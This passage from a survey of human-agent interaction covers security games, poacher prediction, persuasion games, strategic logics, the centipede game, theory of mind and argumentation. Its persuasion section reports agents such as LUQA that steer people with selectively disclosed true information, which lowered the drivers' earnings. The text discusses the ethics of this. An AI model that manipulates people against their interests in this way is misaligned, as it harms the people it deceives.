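Suppose the guard stands by the diamond with probability *p*. On average, going for the diamond is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) to the thief, and going for the painting is worth 2 × *p*, because nobody protects the painting while the guard is at the diamond. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, and each is then worth 4/3. At any other probability, one of the exhibits is worth more than 4/3 to the thief.

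This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds. The thief can watch the museum for months and learn the probabilities, but still can't tell where the guard will be tonight. If the game is zero-sum, the museum's average loss is at most 4/3 whatever the thief does.

An attacker may not have watched the patrols, but the defender can often use the same schedule whether or not a rational attacker has seen it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. This result applies even when the game is not zero-sum, as is the case for many security games.

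Researchers led by Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California used this theory to build patrol planners for American security agencies. From 2007, ARMOR randomized road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, where the condition about patrols holds. IRIS scheduled air marshals on flights from 2009, and PROTECT planned Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports. ARMOR and IRIS assumed a perfectly rational attacker, while PROTECT modeled the attacker with quantal response. Kraus notes that nobody could test these systems in controlled experiments, because their real adversaries were terrorists.

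### The fare-evasion trial

Fare evaders are easier to study. *TRUSTS* (2012) introduced a planner of the same name for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. The patrols are the leader in a Stackelberg game, and each rider responds by choosing whether to buy a ticket.

The early schedules failed when officers fell behind, for instance when they stopped to write a citation. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) simulated officers who gave up their schedule after a delay. With a delay probability of 5 percent, the share of riders who evaded the fare rose from 11 to 74 percent. The researchers therefore built a version that accounts for delays. Officers carried it on a smartphone and could request new instructions from wherever they were.

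They tested this version on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Teams of two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day, following game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and random ones on 10. The officers didn't know which kind of schedule they had. The table gives averages per 30 minutes of patrol. Captures include warnings, citations and arrests.

| Result | Game-theoretic schedule | Random schedule |
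|---|---|---|
| Captures | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The game-theoretic schedules led to significantly more captures than the random ones, even though the officers had improved the random schedules. On 8 of the 10 days with random schedules, the officers used an option to leave the schedule for a place they considered more promising. They never did so with the game-theoretic schedules.

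But officers caught almost the same share of the passengers they checked under both schedules. The planner's advantage came from checking more people, because it used ridership data to send officers to busy trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the most crowded places might have worked as well in a short trial. Over a longer period, riders would learn where those officers stood.

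The trial was also too short to show how riders respond to a patrol strategy, since they had no time to learn it. The researchers describe the trial as a test of a maximin strategy, which in this zero-sum model is the same as the Stackelberg strategy. The result supports the planner but provides little evidence about whether riders behave as the theory predicts.

### Planning for an attacker's mistakes

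In a zero-sum game, a thief's mistakes can't hurt the museum. But suppose the museum loses only 1 if the diamond is stolen, because it is insured, and 5 if the painting is stolen, because it is irreplaceable. The diamond is still worth 4 to the thief, and the painting 2.

The standard solution still puts the guard at the diamond two thirds of the time. This makes the thief indifferent between the diamond and the painting, and the theory assumes that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. Under that assumption, the thief tries for the diamond and the museum loses 1/3 on average. If the thief tries for the painting instead, the average loss is 10/3.

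The museum can protect itself by guarding the painting more. The table compares four plans against a rational thief and against one who follows quantal response with a precision of 1.

| Plan | Time at the diamond | Average loss, rational thief | Average loss, noisy thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational thief | 67% | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| Limit the cost of mistakes | 42% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Assume this noisy thief | 30% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
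| Maximin | 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The second plan needs no model of how the thief makes mistakes. It requires that the museum lose no more from a mistake than the thief does. With the guard at the diamond 42 percent of the time, a thief who tries for the painting gives up 1.5 on average, and the museum loses an extra 1.5.

Tambe, Kraus and their colleagues compared such plans in a laboratory game modeled on the airport, with eight gates and three guards. For each gate, the subjects saw the reward for getting through, the penalty for getting caught and the probability of a guard. They then chose one gate to attack.

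Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) introduced COBRA, an early alternative to assuming a rational attacker, in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. It protects against the choice that is worst for the defender among those that are nearly best for the attacker. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested COBRA against plans based on two psychological models in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*.

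One was prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones and feel losses more strongly than gains. In its usual form, a gain of *x* is worth *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* is worth −2.25 × *x*^0.88. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 3 and a 59 percent chance of a guard earns 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.5 points on average, but its prospect-theory value is −0.9, even before adjusting the probabilities.

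The other model was quantal response, and the plan based on it protected the gates better than COBRA did. Level-k reasoning has no role here because attackers see the guard probabilities and don't have to guess them.

Quantal response then lost to MATCH, a method that didn't try to predict people. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) introduced MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. It limits the losses from mistakes, as the museum's second plan does. The researchers found that plain quantal response failed to fit people's choices in 83 of 100 games, and that its best noise setting varied greatly between games. When they chose 15 games that MATCH had won and refitted the noise for each, MATCH won 8 again and lost none. This comparison favored MATCH because it left out the games where quantal response had done well.

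Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise but changed what attackers want. In their model, subjective-utility quantal response, attackers don't calculate an average payoff. They add up separate impressions of each gate:

attractiveness = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

Nguyen and colleagues used data from only 33 people to estimate how heavily attackers weigh the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty, which is a negative number. The chance of a guard matters most. An extra 10 percentage points deters attackers about as much as 2.7 extra points of reward attract them. The model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 games, compared with 8 for plain quantal response.

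The table shows how often each plan protected the gates significantly better than its rival. The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and the other subjects were online workers.

| Plans compared | Subjects | First plan better | No significant difference | Second plan better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH and quantal response | Workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| Subjective utility and MATCH | Workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
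| Subjective utility and improved MATCH | Workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Subjective utility and MATCH | Experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility and rational attacker | Experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |

Subjective-utility quantal response did best against both novices and experts, although its lead over MATCH was smaller against experts. The experts played more rationally than the novices, but planning for a perfectly rational attacker still gave a lower average result in all 22 games.

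The improved MATCH, which used the same subjective utilities and a tuned limit on losses, performed nearly as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from describing the attackers' preferences better. The margins are probably larger than the usual difference between plans, because the researchers selected games in which the plans differed clearly.

The weights also depend on the setting. In a game with 24 gates and 9 guards, the plan with the old weights beat MATCH 8 times and lost 3 times. With weights fitted to the larger game, it won 11 times and lost once. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that combining subjective utility with prospect theory gives even better predictions, but people in that study did not weight probabilities as prospect theory predicts.

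### Predicting poachers

Wildlife rangers also must patrol many targets with few people, and a first planner for them used subjective-utility quantal response. Poaching records are much poorer data than laboratory choices. Rangers see only the places they patrol, and they miss many well-hidden snares, so a place with no recorded poaching may have had some.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on 13 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. CAPTURE, the most advanced descendant of quantal response, sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80 percent of the park. Decision trees, which sort places by a series of simple questions about features such as terrain and distance to a road, predicted attacks better. They also ran faster, and rangers could check how they reached a prediction.

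In a one-month field test, rangers using the decision trees made ten times as many finds as the historical average. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that hadn't been set yet. The test had no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the predictions.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI Against Poaching* that a five-month controlled field test supported a later hybrid of decision trees and a spatial model. Their own generative model, tested on past records, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 7 percent in one Ugandan park and 10 percent in another. They propose field pilots as a next step.

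Poachers respond to patrols, as a Stackelberg model assumes. Kong and colleagues cite evidence that more patrols in one area reduce poaching there and push some of it into neighboring areas. But poachers may know only where rangers went in the past. A model that fits the behavior of attackers in laboratory experiments can also fail to predict what poachers do.

### Steering people with true information

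A persuasion game has a sender, who knows more, and a receiver, who acts. In the version Kraus and her colleagues studied, the sender is allowed to withhold information but not to lie.

Suppose a traffic center wants drivers to use a toll road. The free road is jammed on 30 mornings out of 100, and a driver pays the toll only if the chance of a jam is at least half. If the center says nothing, the driver never pays. If it always reports the traffic, the driver pays on those 30 mornings.

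The center can do better with a vaguer rule. It warns drivers on all 30 jammed mornings and on 30 of the 70 clear ones, chosen at random. A driver who knows the rule works out that a warning means a 50 percent chance of a jam, and pays on all 60 mornings with a warning. The warning is true in that a jam follows it half the time, but it hides what the center knows about that morning.

*Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2013) presents GTBA, an equilibrium sender that computes the best rule for choosing which message to send. GTBA assumes that the receiver always takes the action with the highest average payoff. The sender has imperfect information, and the receiver has a private type, such as how soon a driver's meeting starts. The sender announces its rule in advance, and the rule never needs more messages than there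 are observations the sender could make.

The researchers tested GTBA on online workers in the United States, each of whom played once. In the road game, drivers chose among a free road and two toll roads. They gained 23 dollars in the game for arriving on time and lost 1 dollar for every minute they were late. Their real bonuses were proportional to these earnings.

People avoided jammed roads even when they had time to spare, and almost ignored their meeting's start time. In the first version of the game, this helped the center, which earned 0.230 per driver, more than twice the 0.105 it would have earned from rational drivers. The drivers earned less than rational ones would have.

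Azaria and colleagues used these choices to build a second sender, LUQA. Its response model applies quantal response to a weighted sum of travel time, toll and traffic, much like the model of attackers in the security games. The model's squared error was 0.065, compared with 0.194 for the weighted sum without noise, 0.295 for quantal response with ordinary payoffs, and 0.89 for the rational model.

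In a second version of the road game, the center scored 1 if the driver chose the most expensive of the roads with the least traffic, and 0 otherwise. With LUQA, 43.1 percent of drivers chose that road, compared with 31.9 percent with GTBA, a significant difference.

The other test was a game about selling sandwiches at a conference. The organizer has a good estimate of how many people will come, and the seller decides how many sandwiches to make. In the version used to compare the two senders, the organizer wanted the seller to make too few. GTBA averaged 0.715 and LUQA 0.728, not a significant difference.

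The researchers think sellers behaved almost rationally because making money was the game's only goal. The fitted model supports this, since each sandwich sold added 0.087 to a seller's utility and each one thrown away subtracted 0.103. Equal weights would maximize average profit, and these are close to equal.

They suggest trying the equilibrium sender on 20 to 25 people first, and collecting more data only if its results differ significantly from what rational receivers would produce. In the road game, ten people were enough to reveal a difference. But a sample this small can miss a smaller difference that still lowers the sender's payoff. The advice is also based on only two games.

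### Persuasion with hotel reviews

The messages in these games were probabilities, but a later series of experiments used ordinary language. In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (2021), a travel agent sees seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sends the customer one review without its score. The customer accepts the hotel or stays at home, and the pair play ten rounds with different hotels.

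In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023), the customer earns a point for accepting a good hotel or rejecting a bad one, and learns the result after every round. The travel agent wants every hotel accepted. It could always send a typical review, which is honest but loses customers when the hotel is mediocre, or always send the most flattering one, which may work until the customer has accepted a few bad hotels. Unlike the traffic center, the travel agent doesn't announce a rule, so the customer has to judge from experience how far to trust the reviews.

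Language makes this harder to model. One review in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2024) praised only the hotel's location and complained about a faulty door card, a dark bathroom and a morning without water. Customers could react to any of these details, whereas a numerical score gives them only one thing to react to.

*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020) compared games played with review texts to games played with scores. People behaved substantially differently in the two. The researchers could explain the differences with an equilibrium analysis, but a designer who had tested an agent only with scores could not have assumed that it would do as well with text.

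### Is the single choice the reason?

Kraus hypothesizes that equilibrium agents do better in security and persuasion games because an attacker or receiver chooses one action, while a negotiator makes many decisions. The evidence doesn't support this very well. The intelligence experts chose one gate per game, and the plan designed for a rational attacker did worse against them than the plan based on a response model. Drivers also made one choice, and the equilibrium sender did worse there too. A responder in the ultimatum game makes only one choice and often refuses the equilibrium offer. Equilibrium agents did well in the contract game and the city game, where people made many decisions.

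The fare-evasion trial is the best field evidence for equilibrium planning, but it compared equilibrium patrols only with random ones. It doesn't show whether equilibrium patrols work better than patrols based on a response model.

People are easier to predict when they make only one choice, because the model doesn't have to cover a long history of offers and promises. Nguyen and colleagues needed only 33 people to fit a useful model, while PAL's designers needed hundreds of long games. But easier prediction helps response models at least as much as it helps equilibrium agents.

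Two other features seem to explain the results better. One is whether the payoffs match what people actually want. They mostly did for the sandwich sellers, but drivers disliked traffic for its own sake. The other is how much the agent loses when the person departs from the equilibrium. If the game is zero-sum, the museum loses nothing extra, but otherwise it can lose a great deal when the thief unexpectedly goes for the painting. In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing.

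The hypothesis could still be partly right, because these games differ in many ways besides the number of choices. A proper test would change only that number. Researchers could do this with the hotel game by comparing an equilibrium sender with a learned one over one round and over ten rounds.

### The ethics of steering

Steering drivers or customers is harder to justify than steering poachers away from elephants, because drivers and customers have done nothing wrong and may lose by it. In the road game, choosing messages with LUQA, which models people better than GTBA, increased the center's earnings. But drivers earned an average of 19.00 dollars in the game, significantly less than the 21.20 they earned with GTBA.

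Azaria and colleagues wrote that this "isn't of great concern", because a center that cares about drivers can include their earnings in its own goals. Kraus gave a similar answer when Gelfand objected to agents that treat people unfairly. This answers the technical question well, since the same algorithm can serve either goal. But the agent's owner still decides which goal it serves, and may profit from ignoring the drivers' interests.

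Forbidding lies does not solve the problem, because people draw poor conclusions from what they aren't told. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports laboratory experiments in which receivers did not become more skeptical about what a sender had left out, even when senders expected them to. Across the six experiments in *Strategic Non-Disclosure*, consumers failed to realize that sellers had withheld information deliberately. Those who did realize it reacted badly only when something drew attention to the omission.

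LUQA steered the drivers in the road game into earning less, even though they had more protection than most users of a navigation app. They knew the center's goal, and the researchers had worked out for them what each message implied about the traffic.

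## Logics of strategy and knowledge, and how people reason

A response model estimates what a person will probably do, but some requirements have to hold whatever the person does. A program that controls a building's doors, for example, should be able to let in every visitor, including those who behave oddly. Logicians have developed languages for stating such requirements exactly, and model checkers can test whether a system meets them.

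### What an agent can guarantee

The best known of these languages is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which the computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997. Its characteristic formula is:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *goal*

It means that the group A, which may be a single agent, has a strategy that eventually brings about the goal, whatever everyone else does. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) explains that other operators can replace F, including X ("in the next state") and G ("always from now on"). G suits safety requirements, such as keeping at least one door locked at all times.

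Suppose an agent controls a building's front and back doors. In each turn it unlocks one of them, and a visitor moves at the same time. There are four states:

| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Outside | The visitor walks to the front door or the back door |
| Front door | The visitor gets in if the agent unlocks the front door, and otherwise waits |
| Back door | The visitor gets in if the agent unlocks the back door, and otherwise waits |
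| Inside | The visitor stays inside |

To check the formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F *inside*, a model checker works backward from the goal and marks the states where the formula is true:

1. It marks Inside, where the visitor has already reached the goal.
2. It marks Front door and Back door, because in each the agent has an action that certainly leads to Inside.
3. It marks Outside, because both of the visitor's moves lead to a marked state.

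The formula is therefore true in all four states. The marks also yield the strategy, which is to unlock whichever door the visitor is at.

Now suppose the visitor can also stay outside. That move leads from Outside back to Outside, so the checker never marks that state and the formula is false there. The formula ⟨⟨agent, visitor⟩⟩ F *inside* is still true, since the two can get the visitor in together. Both results hold even though nearly all visitors walk to a door. ATL is therefore a poor tool for predicting people, but its guarantees hold even for visitors whose behavior a response model would predict wrongly.

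The answer can also change if the agent has imperfect information. Suppose the visitor again has to walk to a door, but the camera breaks and the agent can't tell which door the visitor is at. The agent can no longer follow its old strategy, which requires different actions in two states that now look the same to it. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) points out that a logic that allows such strategies in effect assumes perfect information, even if its model records what the agent can't see.

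An agent without memory has to unlock the same door every time, so a visitor at the other door waits forever and the formula is false at Outside. If the agent can remember which door it unlocked last, it can alternate between them, and the formula is true again. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) reports that checking formulas for agents with a fixed limit on memory is no more complex than for agents with no memory.

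Strategy logic is more expressive than ATL and can refer to particular strategies and compare them. In the stag hunt, ATL can express that the agent has a way to ensure itself 3 points, namely hunting hare. Strategy logic can also express that the game has a Nash equilibrium. This extra expressive power makes formulas much harder to check.

### Strategies that people can find and follow

If the group in an ATL formula includes a person, the formula can be true because of a strategy that no person could carry out, such as one with a separate instruction for each of a million states. Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano therefore proposed natural strategies, which are short lists of rules. The person goes down the list and follows the first rule whose condition holds.

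The complexity of a natural strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. For the doors, the list could be "if the visitor is at the front, unlock the front; otherwise, unlock the back". Its complexity is 2, because each of its two conditions, including "otherwise", is written as one symbol. The formula ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩^≤10 F *ticket* means that a customer has a strategy of complexity 10 or less that guarantees getting a ticket.

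*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2020) applies this to vVote, a voting system that the Australian state of Victoria used in 2014. Its ballots list the candidates in random order. After voting, people destroy the list and keep a receipt with a serial number and their marked preferences, which they can later check against a public website. Without the list, nobody can tell from the receipt whom they voted for.

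| What the voter does | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Votes and checks the receipt on the website | 15 |
| The same, with separate rules for checking the serial number and the preferences | 17 |
| Votes, checks the receipt and makes two optional checks at the polling station | 21 |
| Votes and compares the receipt with the website symbol by symbol | 29 |

The first, second and fourth rows describe much the same behavior in increasing detail, so the scores depend heavily on how finely the modeler divides the task. The scores also leave out time, which Jamroga and colleagues measured separately. By their formula, the symbol-by-symbol check takes 47 steps for a ten-character serial number and eight candidates.

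The requirement that voters be able to verify their vote is tricky to write correctly. One obvious formula requires the voter to have a strategy after which the check succeeds or the voter reports an error. This formula is true even if the voter can report an error without checking anything, so the researchers replaced it with one that requires the check to end in either success or failure. They found the strategies by hand, then used a model checker to confirm, in a few seconds at most, that each one reaches its goal.

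They intended complexity to reflect the mental effort of coming up with a strategy, remembering it and carrying it out, but they did not test this on voters. The game of guessing two thirds of the average suggests that a strategy can be very simple and still hard to find. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0, the lowest number allowed, can never lose. The rule "choose 0" has a complexity of 1, the lowest possible. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) analyzes data in which only 11.9 percent of students chose 0, compared with 37.7 percent of experts recruited at conferences on economics and decision-making.

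Researchers are still extending the formal work on strategic logics. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) adds degrees of truth and limits on resources, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) deals with finding strategies automatically. But nobody seems to have used one of these logics to verify a negotiating agent and then tested that agent with people.

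### Knowledge and common knowledge

Some requirements concern what a person or agent knows. Logicians write K_a φ for "*a* knows φ", which is true if φ holds in every state that *a* can't tell apart from the actual one. When the camera is broken, the agent at the doors knows that the visitor is at one of them but not which one.

Jamroga and colleagues used this operator to express that a voter can't prove how they voted. The coercer and the voter must have no joint strategy, up to a given complexity, that lets the coercer know whether the voter chose a particular candidate. The condition groups the voter with the coercer because the voter might be willing to sell their vote.

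Knowledge can also be about other people's knowledge. Suppose the agent sends a visitor a message to use the front door. Once the visitor reads it, they know the plan, but the agent doesn't know that the visitor knows. A reply fixes this, but then the visitor doesn't know whether the reply arrived. Each further message adds one more level of knowledge about what the other knows. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No finite number of these messages can therefore make the plan common knowledge. Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, describes common knowledge as containing an infinite amount of information.

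In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone sees every move, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Capretta later proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs.

### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger of two growing pots of money. Taking ends the game, and passing doubles both pots. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first experiment. These are the payoffs in their four-turn version:

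| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4, the second player does better by taking $3.20 than by passing for $1.60. The first player foresees this and takes on turn 3, and so on back to turn 1, where the first player takes 40 cents.

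This argument raises a philosophical difficulty because it relies on what the players would do after a pass. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, nobody ever passes, so a pass would show that it wasn't common knowledge and give the other player less reason to expect rational play from then on. The economist Binmore argued that rational players would not necessarily return to backward induction after such a deviation.

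Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, rejected the objection and also gave a proof that avoids it by assuming only that players are rational at the turns they actually reach. Suppose that, with common knowledge of rationality, play could get as far as turn 3 but no further. The second player would then know on turn 2 that passing brings 40 cents and taking brings 80. A rational player would take, so play could not reach turn 3. The same reasoning rules out turns 4 and 2.

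In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter showed that the argument does not need common knowledge of rationality. It is enough for each player to know that the players will be rational at later turns, whatever they did earlier. Binmore's objection matters more than the proofs for an agent that deals with people, because people do pass and the agent then has to decide what to expect from them.

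The first player took the money immediately in 7 percent of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-turn games, 1 percent of the six-turn games and 15 percent of the games with higher stakes, according to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), in Engineering & Science, reports that only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity, while nine always passed.

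A selfish agent should also pass if it expects the person to pass. If the agent moves first and takes, it gets 40 cents. If it passes, it gets 20 cents when the person takes on turn 2, and it can take $1.60 on turn 3 when the person passes. Passing is better on average if the person passes more than one time in seven, and most subjects passed on their first turn.

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the passing by assuming that a few players are altruists, which gives selfish players a reason to imitate them for a while. To test this, they ran a version in which the two pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. The total never grows, so even an altruist who cares about equality or the total has no reason to pass. More than half of the games still continued past the first turn, although all of them ended early. Quantal response equilibrium, which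 allows for mistakes, fitted both experiments without assuming any altruists.

Chess players provide another test, since they are used to thinking ahead. In a 2009 experiment by the economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, 69 percent of the chess players who faced one another took the money on the first turn, including all 26 grandmasters. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 players at two American tournaments. Only 3.9 percent of the games ended on the first turn, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first took the money.

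In another game, the same players took turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reached exactly 100 won $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. This game requires reasoning backward but doesn't require trusting the other player to be rational. Altruism hardly matters because one player wins everything. Nearly 60 percent of the chess players found the solution. None of those who solved it perfectly stopped on the first turn of the centipede game.

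Passing is therefore poor evidence that someone can't think ahead. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different experiment. At least 60 percent of the subjects departed from common belief in rationality for reasons other than limited ability. An agent that takes a pass as a sign of incompetence could badly mispredict what the person will do next.

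The way researchers ask for choices can also affect what people choose. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had people play six centipede games both turn by turn and by choosing in advance when to stop. The two methods are equivalent in standard game theory, but people stopped later when they chose in advance.

A cognitive hierarchy model predicted this difference. In the four-turn game, a level-0 player who decides at random on each turn takes at the first opportunity with probability one half. One who chooses at random among the plans "take the first time", "take the second time" and "never take" does so with probability one third. Higher-level players expect this lower rate and wait longer themselves. A designer who collects people's plans on a form could therefore build an agent that expects too much patience in live play.

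### How deeply people reason about others

Theory of mind is reasoning about what others believe, want or intend. It is first-order if a player thinks about what the other wants, and second-order if the player also thinks about what the other thinks of them. The psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang introduced a small game in 2002 that can distinguish the two. Here is an example:

| Outcome | First player gets | Second player gets |
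|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 |

The first player either stops at A or goes on, and the second then either stops at B or goes on. If both go on, the first player chooses C or D. A first-order reasoner sees that the second player wants D, expects them to go past B, and so stops at A. A second-order reasoner realizes that the second player can foresee that the first will choose C over D. The second player will therefore stop at B to avoid a payoff of 1, so the first player should go on and collect 4.

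In Hedden and Zhang's experiment and a later one, people predicted the other player's move correctly in only 60 to 70 percent of such games, even near the end. *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games* (Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues, 2018) tested three ways to help 93 students. One was a version called Marble Drop, in which players open trapdoors to guide a marble toward the darkest marble of their own color. Students called it insightful, but it made no difference to their accuracy.

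Asking students to predict the other player's move helped, but most of the benefit disappeared when the questions stopped. The lasting improvement came from training that began with one-decision games and moved on to games with two and then three decisions. Students who trained this way were much more accurate than those who practiced only on three-decision games that didn't require second-order reasoning.

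A correct prediction did not always lead to the right choice. Students who had to make predictions made choices that didn't match them in 191 games (12.6 percent), and in 122 of those games the student stopped at once. Verbrugge and colleagues point out that this can be sensible, because stopping guaranteed 3 points, while going on risked ending with 1 or 2 if the other player did something unexpected. A person may likewise fully understand an agent's strategy but not trust it enough to rely on it.

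People can also reach the backward-induction answer without using backward induction. Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012), in *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind*, tracked the eyes of 23 students playing Marble Drop. They told the students that the opponent was a computer that would take the students' last choice into account. After stepwise training, the students chose correctly about 90 percent of the time. But they mostly began by looking from the first outcome toward the last, and later looked in both directions about equally. They probably reasoned forward and went back when they found they had passed a better outcome.

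To study differences in how people reason, the logician Sujata Ghosh worked with Meijering and Verbrugge on a method for turning formulas into cognitive models. They write each possible way of reasoning as a formula detailed enough to include single steps, such as comparing two payoffs. They then translate the formula into rules for a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates human memory and attention. Because each simulated step takes time, the model predicts how long a decision takes as well as what the person chooses.

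For example, backward induction requires three comparisons in the game above: C with D for the first player, B with C for the second, and A with B for the first. Suppose someone who reasons forward and then goes back makes six comparisons, and each comparison takes one second. Both go on to B, but the backward reasoner takes three seconds and the other takes six. Response times can therefore help distinguish theories that predict the same choice. The predictions depend on the time the architecture assigns to each step, and researchers have mainly applied the method to small turn-taking games, where they can list the steps.

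### Negotiating with agents that have a theory of mind

Verbrugge and colleagues illustrate the importance of second-order reasoning in negotiation with the 1978 Camp David talks. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, presented a tough proposal but gave the American mediator, Jimmy Carter, a letter with his fallback positions. The Israeli leader, Menachem Begin, knew about the letter, though not exactly what it contained, and pushed toward those positions. Sadat had failed to consider what Begin knew about Carter's knowledge.

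Harmen de Weerd, Verbrugge and Bart Verheij built agents with different orders of theory of mind and had them trade chips in Colored Trails without knowing each other's goals. A zero-order agent learns only which offers its partner tends to accept. A first-order agent puts itself in its partner's position to infer the partner's goal from the offers it receives. A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal, so it can ask for a particular chip partly to signal its goal. In simulations published in 2017, first-order reasoning helped the agents only a little, but second-order reasoning helped a great deal.

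The researchers also had people negotiate with these agents, and found that people used second-order reasoning when their partner could too. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge report a similar adjustment in the Mod game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors in which players try to choose the number just above their opponent's. They found that people who knew they were playing second- and third-order agents reasoned up to the fourth order and scored higher as a result. Most experiments have found much shallower reasoning, but the Mod game is purely competitive and involves no offers.

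If people adjust like this, an agent can't treat the depth of a person's reasoning as a fixed trait. A designer who measures it against a simple agent may underestimate how well the same person will anticipate a more sophisticated agent.

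## Logical models of argument

Negotiators exchange reasons as well as offers, and researchers have built logical models of how reasons support and defeat one another. Such a model might identify good arguments, predict which arguments people will make, or help an agent choose what to say, and each use needs its own evidence.

### Arguments that survive attack

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which record only which arguments attack which and ignore what they are about. Suppose some colleagues are discussing where to hold a retreat:

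| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: We should go to London | B |
| B: We should go to Lisbon | A |
| C: The London hotels are full that week | A |
| D: That hotel list is from last year | C |

A set of arguments defends a member if it attacks everything that attacks that member. The set is admissible if it defends all its members and none of them attack each other. A and D together are admissible, because A attacks B and D attacks C. A alone is not admissible, because C attacks A and A does not attack C.

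The grounded set contains only what a cautious reasoner has to accept:

1. Nothing attacks D, so the reasoner accepts it.
2. D attacks C, so the reasoner rejects C.
3. A and B now have only each other as attackers, so the reasoner leaves both undecided.

The grounded set is therefore just D. A preferred set is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. There are two here, A with D and B with D, and someone could consistently defend either. Both are also stable, meaning that each attacks every argument it leaves out. If someone adds the argument that the Lisbon office has closed, which attacks B, the grounded set grows to include the new argument and A, and the dispute is settled in favor of London.

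Experiments with people have used a richer version, the bipolar framework, in which arguments can also support each other. In one example, a husband or wife proposes buying an SUV, and the other objects that it is too expensive. Four further arguments are available:

| Argument | Relation to the others |
|---|---|
| Good car loans are available | Attacks "too expensive" |
| Interest on car loans will be high | Attacks "good car loans" |
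| Taxes on SUVs are high | Supports "too expensive" |
| SUVs are very safe | Supports buying one |

Some models also give each argument a strength between −1 and 1:

strength = 1 / (1 + attack) − 1 / (1 + support)

Each attacker adds half of (its strength + 1) to the attack, and each supporter adds to the support in the same way. An argument with no attackers or supporters has a strength of 0. The loan argument has one attacker of strength 0, so its strength is 1 / 1.5 − 1 = −0.33. "Too expensive" has a strength of 0.08, because its supporter is stronger than its attacker, and buying the SUV has a strength of −0.02.

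### Threats, promises and appeals

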